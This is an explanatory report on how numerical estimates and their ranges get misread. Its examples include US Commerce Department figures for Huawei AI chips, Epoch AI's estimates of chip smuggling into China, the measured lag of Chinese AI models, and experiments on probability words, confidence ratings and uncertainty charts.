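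The team then reanalysed an earlier experiment in which AI models ranked equally qualified CVs that differed only in the applicants' names. They divided the selection rate of the less favoured group by that of the more favoured one, so 1 means equal treatment. For white and Black men's CVs, one model's ratio averaged 0.763, with a 95% interval of 0.759 to 0.768. That interval covers only the average. The ratio itself varied from 0.042 to 1 between job descriptions and sets of candidates. A job applicant who saw only the average and its interval might wrongly conclude that the ratio is always about 0.76.

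The chance of discrimination depended on the threshold. A common rule of thumb counts any ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory, and 55% of cases fell below it. A stricter test, based on statistical significance, set the threshold at 0.666, and 21% of cases fell below that. Wilson and colleagues suggest combining the two results by saying that the chance of harm is at least 19.67% and at most 56.70%. This range runs from the bottom of the lower interval to the top of the higher one. As with the two Iraq surveys, the midpoint, about 38%, is well outside both intervals.

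## How are rival AI developers assessed, and what happens to the figures?

An outside evaluator can test a rival's AI model once the developer has released it. The chips the developer will use for its next model are harder to observe, so governments and research institutes estimate how many it can make, buy or smuggle. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department gave Congress one such estimate. Its wording changed over the following year as people repeated it in news stories, congressional letters, an interview and a think-tank report.

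### An estimate becomes a ceiling

In early June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, testified to a Senate committee about Huawei's Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. According to Wccftech's *US Commerce Secretary says China is far behind in the chip race*, he estimated that China could probably make about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those that train AI systems or run smartphones. That total can't include smartphone chips, because Chinese factories make more than 50 million of them a year, as Chris McGuire, a former US national-security official, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

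On 12 June Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of export controls, answered questions from a House subcommittee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025). According to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Congressman Bill Huizenga asked whether Lutnick's figure was the government's formal one, and whether it covered Huawei's AI chips or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler replied that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", and that he expected "most or all of that" to go to companies in China.

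Huizenga now knew which chips the figure covered, but "about 200,000" had become an upper limit, with no central value, lower bound or probability. Kessler then treated that limit as an actual amount by talking about delivering "most" of it.

It isn't clear whether the department's central estimate was lower than 200,000. If its analysts thought 200,000 most likely and Kessler added "at or below" out of caution, readers who took 200,000 as the estimate understood the department correctly. If the analysts' median was 120,000, those readers' figure was two thirds too high.

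### From "at or below" to "about"

Bloomberg reported the same day that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" Ascend chips, in a story that also appeared as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). By writing "just", Bloomberg presented the number as small rather than as a ceiling. The story's web address contains the words "no more than", so an earlier headline may have kept the ceiling.

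Other outlets kept the ceiling. Investing.com's *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) has it in the headline, and Zafar's headline includes "at most". *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler's sentence in full but omits the ceiling from its title.

At the hearing, Congressman Ami Bera called 200,000 "a surprisingly small number". His reaction fits the experiments in which a stated maximum made a quantity seem small. Kessler seems to have expected this reaction, because he warned Congress against "a false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly.

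Five weeks later, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), used the figure in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He urged Lutnick not to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Citing the Bloomberg story, he wrote that Kessler had estimated that Huawei could make "about 200,000" advanced chips. He argued that Chinese companies couldn't match Nvidia's scale, so banning the H20 was unlikely to shift demand to them.

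In a second letter in August, the House Select Committee on the CCP put the number at "only up to 200,000". This again gave the figure as a maximum, and Moolenaar added that Huawei would make these chips "indigenously".

McGuire's interview with ChinaTalk is the clearest example of a ceiling being read as an estimate. He cited a Bloomberg headline saying that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 chips in 2026, which implied 300,000 in 2025. He said this "validates Commerce's numbers of 200,000" because the two figures were roughly similar. But Kessler had given 200,000 as a ceiling, which 300,000 would exceed by half. The higher figure supports the department's only if 200,000 was a rough central estimate.

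A committee chairman and a former official both repeated a ceiling as if it were an estimate. That doesn't prove that either misunderstood Kessler, because they may have been repeating Lutnick, who had said "about 200,000" first.

Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, gave a higher figure, writing that Huawei's output was "potentially at 700k+ units" (quoted in Saleem, *Mizuho*). TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) similarly drops both the "potentially" and the plus sign.

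### Dies, chips and interests

Most other estimates for 2025 were several times Kessler's ceiling. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver over 800,000 chips of two models, the 910B and the more powerful 910C. The Wire China obtained a report in which Nvidia told the US government that Huawei would sell 1 million. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published in September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis used their own model to forecast 805,000 finished chips and called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

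The last row of the table is a later count by the market-research firm IDC, from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

| Who | Figure for 2025 | What it counts | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | at or below 200,000 | Ascend production capacity | A low figure suggests that its export controls work |
| Wall Street Journal | over 800,000 | 910B and 910C chips to be delivered | None obvious |
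| Mizuho | 700,000 or more | 910A, 910B and 910C units | Advises investors, here in a note recommending Nvidia |
| Nvidia | 1 million | chips sold | Wanted permission to sell its own chips in China |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | finished chips, including foreign-made parts | Sells research and favours tighter controls |
| IDC | about 812,000 | chips shipped | Sells market data |

These interests are worth knowing, but they don't settle which figure is right. Nvidia's high number supported its case that export controls were only helping Huawei. McGuire, who helped design the controls, complained that companies began overstating Chinese chips once the government was willing to approve sales of American chips slightly better than China's best. But SemiAnalysis also supports the controls, and its estimate is four times the government's.

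The high estimates aren't independent of each other either. According to The Wire China, Nvidia did no modelling of its own and relied on outside groups, including SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's best estimate was about 800,000 chips, 600,000 of them 910Cs, but Epoch took the 910C figure largely from SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis had the most detailed model.

Some of the confusion arises because people use "chip" both for a die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and for the finished product, which packages dies with stacks of fast memory. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls. In December another letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP called these nearly three million "chips", but they would be enough for only about 1.45 million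 910Cs.

SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000 finished chips consists of 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs, which together contain about 1.46 million dies. Epoch AI estimates a similar mix and converts it into about 530,000 H100-equivalents. All three totals measure roughly the same output, so someone can make Huawei look strong or weak by choosing among them, without saying anything false.

Memory could also limit Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had bought 13 million stacks of fast memory from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected Chinese factories to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Once the imported stacks ran out, Huawei's output could therefore fall in 2026 even if its supply of dies grew.

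That forecast for 2026 seems to have been misdated to 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's report from December 2025, gives 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips as SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025. Tom's Hardware repeated the figure and the year in *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*. Someone who read only these two texts would think that SemiAnalysis broadly agreed with the Commerce Department.

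### Was the ceiling too low?

By IDC's count, Huawei shipped four times as many chips in 2025 as Kessler had said it could make. SemiAnalysis's forecast was within 1% of IDC's figure, and Nvidia's was 23% above it.

This doesn't quite prove Kessler wrong, because shipments aren't the same as production capacity, and Huawei could ship chips made from foreign parts it had stockpiled. The December letter cites an analysis by the firm TechInsights, which found that TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix had made critical components of the 910C. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Moolenaar's word "indigenously" fits this explanation, but Kessler's answer to Huizenga didn't include that condition.

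If that was what he meant, the ceiling may have been correct, or even too high. McGuire thinks Chinese factories may have made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs, and China's own production of the necessary memory had barely begun. But a policymaker who wanted to know how much computing power Huawei could supply in 2025 needed the larger number, because a chip with Taiwanese dies works just as well.

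Repeating the ceiling as an estimate partly offset a separate error, which was that the ceiling was too low. Suppose again that the department's median was 120,000. A reporter who wrote "about 200,000" overstated the department's view, but was closer to IDC's 812,000 than one who reported the median correctly. As with the missile gap, any error in the estimate was far larger than the error from misreading it, though this time the official figure was too low.

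The remedies also differ, since a journalist can keep the words "at or below", but only the department can say which chips it counted. Kessler testified again on his bureau's budget in July 2026, three months after IDC's count became public. His prepared statement (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*) contains no figure for Huawei's production.

Whether the error matters depends on the policy. McGuire calculated that even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. He called 800,000 an "aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate, but the Wall Street Journal and SemiAnalysis had already published figures of that size. Because his calculation already used the higher figure, correcting the error doesn't change his conclusion that Huawei was far behind.

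Moolenaar's arguments depend more on the number. IDC found that all Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI chips, 41% of the Chinese market, which weakens his claim that they couldn't replace much of what Nvidia sold. His August letter also proposed limiting China's total computing power, from its own production and imports, to 10% of America's. A regulator who assumed that Huawei made 200,000 910Cs would count them as about 153,000 H100-equivalents. A regulator who used Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents would allow about 375,000 fewer to be imported.

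In December 2025 the government used a high estimate instead. President Trump had decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in the December letter, the decision took into account estimates that Huawei's capacity for 910Cs would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Moolenaar asked to see the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* later reported that Huawei was aiming for about 750,000 chips of a newer model, the 950PR, in 2026. That target covers only one model, so it can't show whether the estimate of a few million 910Cs was realistic.

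### Estimating smuggled chips

China also gets smuggled chips, which nobody can count directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents and the 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which is generally legal.

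Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling in two ways. It based one estimate on diversion, the stage when chips leave legitimate supply chains, and the other on the market in China where dealers resell them. Every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. One is an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other is based on reports of chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI reduced the total because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers had reached China.

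Epoch AI then divided its estimate of detected smuggling by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect, for which it used a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10 to 80%. The resulting median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that roughly 130,000 were detected. The same 130,000 would mean a total of 1.3 million if the detection rate were 10%, and about 160,000 if it were 80%. Epoch AI's 90% interval for diversion is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of its width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

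Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, and argued that catching one repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. These comparisons are reasonable but loose. The report also gives the upper limit as 80% in the text but 60% in a footnote. Using 60% would raise the low end of the estimate in the calculation above from about 160,000 to about 220,000.

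Epoch AI estimated the number of chips resold in 2024 by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold. It estimated that there were 38 to 150 dealers and that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, which gives roughly 120,000 chips for the year.

The model allows for errors that affect all dealers at once. Epoch AI split 2025 into three periods because a ban on H20 sales between April and July had increased demand for smuggled chips. It applied one shared error to all three periods so that their errors wouldn't cancel out. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and scaled up the total to include the rest. The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

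Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging simulated totals from both, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median, 660,000, is higher than the plain average of the two medians, 615,000, even though the lower estimate had more weight. According to the report, averaging draws from distributions with long upper tails raises the median and narrows the interval. The combined lower bound, 290,000, is above both original lower bounds.

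This method suits two estimates with unrelated errors, but these two may count some of the same chips, and one may be much better than the other. The alternative is to average the probabilities, as an analyst might with two experts who hold rival theories. If both distributions are roughly lognormal and have equal weight, this gives a median of about 600,000 and a 90% interval of roughly 195,000 to 1.9 million.

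The choice affects one of the report's firmer claims, that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000. The chance is about 94% under the combined distribution but about 80% under the diversion estimate alone.

Other estimates offer limited support. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both he and Epoch AI built on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, so some agreement was to be expected. Epoch AI's median is 47% higher than his in computing power but only 23% higher in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest models.

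### Did smugglers supply most of China's computing power?

A reader who takes the midpoint of Epoch AI's interval gets 945,000 H100-equivalents, 43% above the median. On a lognormal approximation, the true total has only about a one in four chance of exceeding that midpoint.

The difference matters for a claim that could influence policy. Epoch AI writes that at the upper bound, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power. It also says that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents is roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which puts that supply at about 1.2 million. The table uses the 1.2 million figure to calculate the smuggled share.

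| Figure the reader uses | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 290,000 | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 35% |
| Midpoint | 945,000 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 1.6 million | 57% |

Of these four figures, only the upper bound supports the claim that most of China's AI chips were contraband. For the claim to be true, smugglers would have to have moved more than about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and the chance of that is roughly one in eight. The calculation ignores uncertainty about the legal and domestic supply, which would change the odds somewhat. Still, an official who made this claim to Congress would be presenting an unlikely possibility as a finding.

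A weaker claim, that smuggling is large enough to matter, holds across the whole interval. Even at the lower bound, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's computing power, though investigators would already know about most of them, so the case for spending more on detection would be weaker. In his July 2026 statement, Kessler asked Congress to raise his enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million because its officers had more cases than they could handle, but he gave no estimate of total smuggling.

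### How many months behind?

Analysts often express the gap between two countries' or companies' AI models in months. They take the trailing model's score, find when the leader first reached that score, and count the months from then until the trailing model's release.

A rival's lag in months depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose the leader's score rises by 12 points a year and the rival is 4 points behind, so the lag is four months. If the leader speeds up to 24 points a year, the same 4 points become a lag of two months, although the rival is no closer in ability. Errors in the score also change the lag, so if the rival's true score is 2 points lower than measured, the lag at the original rate is six months, not four.

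A lag that sounds short can also mean a large difference in ability. In METR's results, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, a model four months behind the leader would have about half the leader's time horizon.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind closed ones. This estimate does not measure the gap between China and the United States, because American companies also publish open models and some Chinese models are closed. Readers may confuse the two gaps because Chinese companies make many of the best open models.

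In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The institute tested particular models on one kind of work, so its range is neither an interval around Epoch AI's figure of four months nor a less certain version of it, although it can be mistaken for either.

Suppose two Chinese models are estimated to be four and seven months behind American models, and each estimate could be off by two months in either direction. More testing would reduce those errors, but not the real difference between the two models. The midpoint, five and a half months, describes neither model. Someone who wants to know how soon any Chinese developer will match an American capability needs the better model's lag, which is estimated at four months but could be as little as two. A reader who took "four to seven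 months" as the uncertainty range for a single national gap would wrongly think two months was very unlikely.

The gap also varies by task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in September 2025. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. If a country is two months behind in one field and ten in another, "two to ten months" describes the variation between fields, and an analyst might know each gap quite precisely. The British figure for cyber tasks therefore can't be applied to Chinese AI in general.

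Officials have mixed up larger categories than these. In June 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said China was three to six months behind. The White House later explained that he meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Estimates for chips also vary with the comparison used. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Huawei's published plans included no chip as good as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, until late 2027. By that measure China is five years behind. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, has said China is "nanoseconds behind", but he was trying to win permission to sell chips there.

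### Unreleased models

Evaluators can usually test only the models that a developer has released, so the lags they calculate depend on release dates. A developer may have used a model internally for months before that. The gap between what two developers have built is:

measured lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Suppose the measured lag is four months. If the leader holds its models back for five months and the follower releases its own after one, the real gap is eight months. If the delays are reversed, there is no gap. An evaluator who doesn't know the delays can't tell whether the measured lag is too long or too short, and using more test tasks won't help.

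GPT-6 Astra, for example, was still unreleased when OpenAI warned in August 2026 about its possible cyber abilities, so anyone who compared released models that month would have judged OpenAI by an older model. Outsiders knew about Astra because OpenAI chose to announce it, and they would have had no such warning about a similar model from a developer that kept quiet.

Early access to unreleased models helps an evaluator compare two countries' models only if it has that access for both countries. An institute that tests one country's unreleased models against the other's released ones will overstate the first country's lead.

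Chip estimates offer a partial check, because a developer can't have trained a hidden model that needed more computing power than it had. But they give only an upper limit, which for a Chinese developer depends on how many chips Huawei made and how many were smuggled in. An analyst who used the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips and ignored smuggling could set the limit far too low and wrongly rule out a model that already existed.

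## Which wording and which charts make a range harder to misread?

When Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make "at or below 200,000" AI chips, several people repeated the number without "at or below". Analysts can choose wording and charts that are harder to misread. Researchers have tested some of the options, but mostly on members of the public, and more often with the probability of an event than with a range of amounts.

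### Probability words

In March 1951 American intelligence warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the warning, what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about 65%, and that the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

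Kent wanted analysts to use a few expressions consistently, each for its own range of probabilities. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He reserved "possible" for cases in which analysts could not give odds. A survey from the same period showed the need for a shared scale. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

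Intelligence agencies now use scales like Kent's. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a yardstick in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and other British agencies use an updated form. The current British figures in the table come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the NATO figures come from Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021).

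| Kent, 1964 | United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | – |
| – | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Highly likely: over 90% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
| About even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
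| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| – | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Highly unlikely: under 10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 5% or less | – |

The same word can mean different probabilities in allied reports. An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" in an American report and only "likely" in a NATO one.

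These scales apply to events, so an analyst estimating an amount has to turn it into an event to use one. In the chip example, the event could be that the rival has more than 400,000 chips, which has a 5% chance. A British analyst would call that a "remote chance". An American could choose between "very unlikely" and "almost no chance", because 5% is on the boundary. Either American term is better than "the rival could have 400,000 chips", which a reader may take as an even chance. But "almost no chance" might lead an official to ignore a risk worth preparing for if a chip shortage would do enough damage. Stating the chance as 5% avoids both problems.

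### Numbers next to the words

A scale helps only if readers know it, and most agencies print it in a separate table or box. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the American scale to 924 volunteers from the general public, just over half of them Australian. Everyone read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating. One group saw the numerical range in brackets after each probability term. A second could click on a link to the full table, a third could hover over the term to see the range, and a control group had no numbers.

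Participants then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, so an answer of 1–15% shares 10 of the 19 percentage points that the two ranges cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 66% with the numbers in brackets and 32% with no numbers. The link and the hovering text did not help much.

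One reason may be that people don't look things up. Budescu and colleagues found, in an earlier study of climate reports that Wintle and colleagues extended, that participants opened the table only about one time in eight.

Mandel and Irwin tested whether the words are necessary. They told 1,202 Canadians and Americans about 1,000 civilians in a humanitarian crisis and gave them an analyst's forecast that half the civilians would survive (or, in another version, die). Everyone first saw NATO's scale, but some saw it without numbers. The forecast gave the chance as "likely" or "unlikely" alone, as one of those words with its range, or as the range alone.

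| Format, among people who had seen NATO's full scale | Best estimate inside NATO's range |
|---|---|
| Word only | 40% |
| Word with numerical range | 69% |
| Numerical range only | 69% |

When people saw only words, their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. More than a third of them gave an answer between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw words and numbers and 6% of those who saw numbers alone. Some probably meant "I don't know". The forecast was also oddly phrased. It used the words "likely that half of these civilians will survive", and people may have copied the "half" as the probability.

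In both experiments, participants who could see the numbers could simply repeat them, so the results may be weak evidence of how well they understood the forecast. Repeating a range correctly is still useful, since an official who repeats "55–80%" won't turn it into "almost certain". But nearly a third of Mandel and Irwin's participants gave a best estimate outside a range that was on the screen, which suggests that no format will work for everyone.

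Adding a word to the number did not help, and in other cases it can do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the risks of a cancer treatment. Some participants read only a ceiling, such as "up to 1 in 10", and others also read a word, such as "common". Both groups tended to overestimate the risks, but those who saw the word overestimated them far more. Readers may also overestimate the number of chips when an analyst writes "a substantial stock of up to 400,000 chips", though none of these studies tested estimates of weapons or chips.

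### Likelihood and confidence

American and British analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. This rating is separate from the likelihood of the event. Two analysts can each put the chance of an attack at 60%, one based on years of good reporting and the other on a single informant. The second estimate is more likely to change when new evidence arrives.

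The UK government bases the rating on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or volatile the subject is. A written statement explains what is causing the doubt and, where possible, what would reduce it. For the chip stock, an American analyst could write:

> It is very unlikely that the rival has more than 400,000 working advanced chips. We have low confidence in this judgement because one informant supplied two of the three figures behind it.

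A hurried reader might combine the two sentences and conclude that the rival may well have more than 400,000. Readers can also mistake "high confidence" for "highly likely", so ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

Senior American readers had complained of confusion when both kinds of statement appeared together, according to a paper by the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff. In 2013 a senior intelligence official, Robert Cardillo, told the drafters of the president's daily briefing to separate them, and the 2015 directive extended the rule. The paper, which covers events up to April 2019, concludes that this did not end the confusion. Agencies defined confidence differently, and most products seemed to get a "moderate" rating by default.

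Likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent, which is part of the difficulty. In the paper's example, an analyst reports with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow. This report makes no sense, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2023) tested whether participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, confused confidence with probability. A confidence rating should affect how wide a range people imagine around an estimate, but it had more effect on where they put the estimate. The analysts also confused the two, so a longer explanation for policymakers is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

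An interval around an estimated amount can convey much of what a confidence rating would, because poor evidence should make the interval wider. American analysts in the 1950s used confidence levels to express margins of error in estimated numbers. The most useful addition is whatever the interval leaves out, such as the possibility that the informant invented the shipments. This is an inference from how intervals work, and none of these studies tested it.

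### How numbers affect officials

Officials and scholars have often argued that numbers make a guess look scientific, which leads decision-makers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Similarly, the UK government says it prefers words because readers may think "55%" is more precise than it is.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this argument on 407 national-security professionals attending two advanced military education programmes. Most were American officers, typically lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. Of all the participants in the experiments discussed here, they are the closest to senior decision-makers.

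Participants read about proposed operations and rated their support from 1 to 7. In one operation, special forces would try to rescue three hostages from a compound in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if they were, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. Others read 65% and 80% instead of those words.

| Group | Operations | Support with words | Support with numbers |
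|---|---|---|---|
| 208 professionals | Rescue, drone strike, aid to local forces | – | 0.10 points lower (not significant) |
| 199 professionals | Rescue only | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| 1,458 online participants | Rescue, drone strike, aid to local forces | – | 0.45 points lower |

The effect on professionals is less general than a summary of the experiment might suggest. In the larger group, numbers made no significant difference overall, though they lowered support for one version of the rescue by 0.92 points. The other group saw only that version, and numbers lowered their support by 0.81 points. Numbers made neither group more willing to act, contrary to what the argument against using them predicts.

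Numbers also made people more willing to gather further information. Among the 199 professionals who considered only the rescue, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

Perhaps the numbers helped people see how risky the rescue was. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are in the compound and an 80% chance of saving them if they are, the overall chance of success is only 52%. People can't do this calculation with "likely" and "very likely". Friedman and colleagues don't know whether participants reasoned this way or just disliked making decisions from numbers. Extra caution also isn't always better, since hostages may die while officials wait.

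In a second experiment, analysts were less accurate when asked for numbers than when asked to choose from words. The 208 professionals answered questions such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven words. Friedman and colleagues scored each answer by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Those who gave percentages scored 14% worse on average.

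The reason was overconfidence. Percentages averaged 26 points from 50%, while answers in words averaged only 19. The scale may explain some of this, because its lowest word, "remote", covered everything from 0 to 14%, so nobody using words could claim to be 99% sure. With other ways of converting the words, the gap narrowed to between 6% and 11%. The gap was largest among the weakest forecasters, and there was no significant difference in the better half of the group.

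Numbers therefore seem safer for readers than for untrained writers. Friedman and colleagues cite evidence that an hour of training can markedly reduce overconfidence, and ODNI requires agencies to train their analysts in its standards every year. However, participants in the experiment judged the probabilities of events, so it can't show whether an official would mistake the top of a range for its middle.

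### Do ranges reduce trust?

An analyst might also leave out the range for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, people read an official figure for unemployment, the number of tigers in India, or global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

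The table combines comparable results from the four online experiments. The effect size, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Added to the figure | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Verbal warning | −0.55 | −0.21 |

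A vague warning thus reduced trust in the number more than three times as much as a range did. That makes sense, because "somewhat higher or lower" doesn't tell readers how much higher or lower. The small loss of trust from the range isn't necessarily a problem, since readers should rely a little less on a number once they learn it is uncertain.

The third experiment compared a bare range with a range that included a central value. About 1,200 people read a mock news article on unemployment, and one group read that it had fallen by "between 17,000 and 215,000". That group trusted the number about half a point less, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw only the figure 116,000. When the article gave 116,000 with the range in brackets, trust did not fall significantly. This is direct evidence for giving a central value, although the researchers asked about trust, not which number people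 considered most likely.

In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Some read that the rate was 3.9%, and others that it was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much as the other readers did.

These ranges were mostly narrow and came from official statistics. A range as wide as the one for the chip stock, whose top is 16 times its bottom, might reduce trust more. The limited evidence on width is encouraging. Van der Bles and colleagues also tried halving and doubling the range for unemployment, and neither changed how uncertain people thought the figure was. But this also means readers may not notice when an estimate becomes much less precise. The wording in the first experiment may also have misled them, because it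 called the ends of a 95% interval the "minimum" and "maximum", which implies that the true figure can't lie outside the interval.

### Tables, curves and dots

Charts have had mixed results. In the temperature experiments described earlier, many people misread a bracket showing an interval, but nearly all understood the same information in words. McDowell and Kause (2021), in *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats*, recruited about 1,700 people online and showed them the benefits of a treatment in a table, a bar graph or an array of small icons. They found no differences between the three formats, though they couldn't rule out small ones.

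The content of the display mattered more. When McDowell and Kause gave no estimate and said only that evidence was lacking, participants guessed that the treatment would improve outcomes by 30–50% compared with a placebo. A reader who gets no central value is likely to supply one, and it may be far too optimistic or pessimistic.

McDowell and Kause cite work by Newman and Scholl in which people reading bar graphs judged values inside a bar more likely than values beyond its end, even when the chart gave no reason to. If a bar rises from zero to 100,000 chips and a thin line marks the interval from 25,000 to 400,000, readers would probably give too little weight to values above 100,000. Other researchers reduced the error by shading only the interval, so an analyst who uses a chart should leave out the bar.

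A plot of the distribution shows the skew that a bare range hides, but it draws attention to the peak. Ibrekk and Morgan (1987) tested nine kinds of display in *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People* and found that when a chart did not mark the mean, people asked for a best estimate tended to give the most likely value instead. On an ordinary scale, the curve for the chip stock peaks at about 49,000, so a reader who chose the peak would give a figure half the median. The analyst can mark the median with a labelled line, much as Ibrekk and Morgan recommended for the mean.

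A logarithmic scale would put the peak at the median, but many people can't read one. In a 2020 experiment by Romano and colleagues, about 84% of Americans correctly answered a basic question about a graph of Covid-19 deaths on an ordinary scale, compared with only about 41% on a logarithmic scale.

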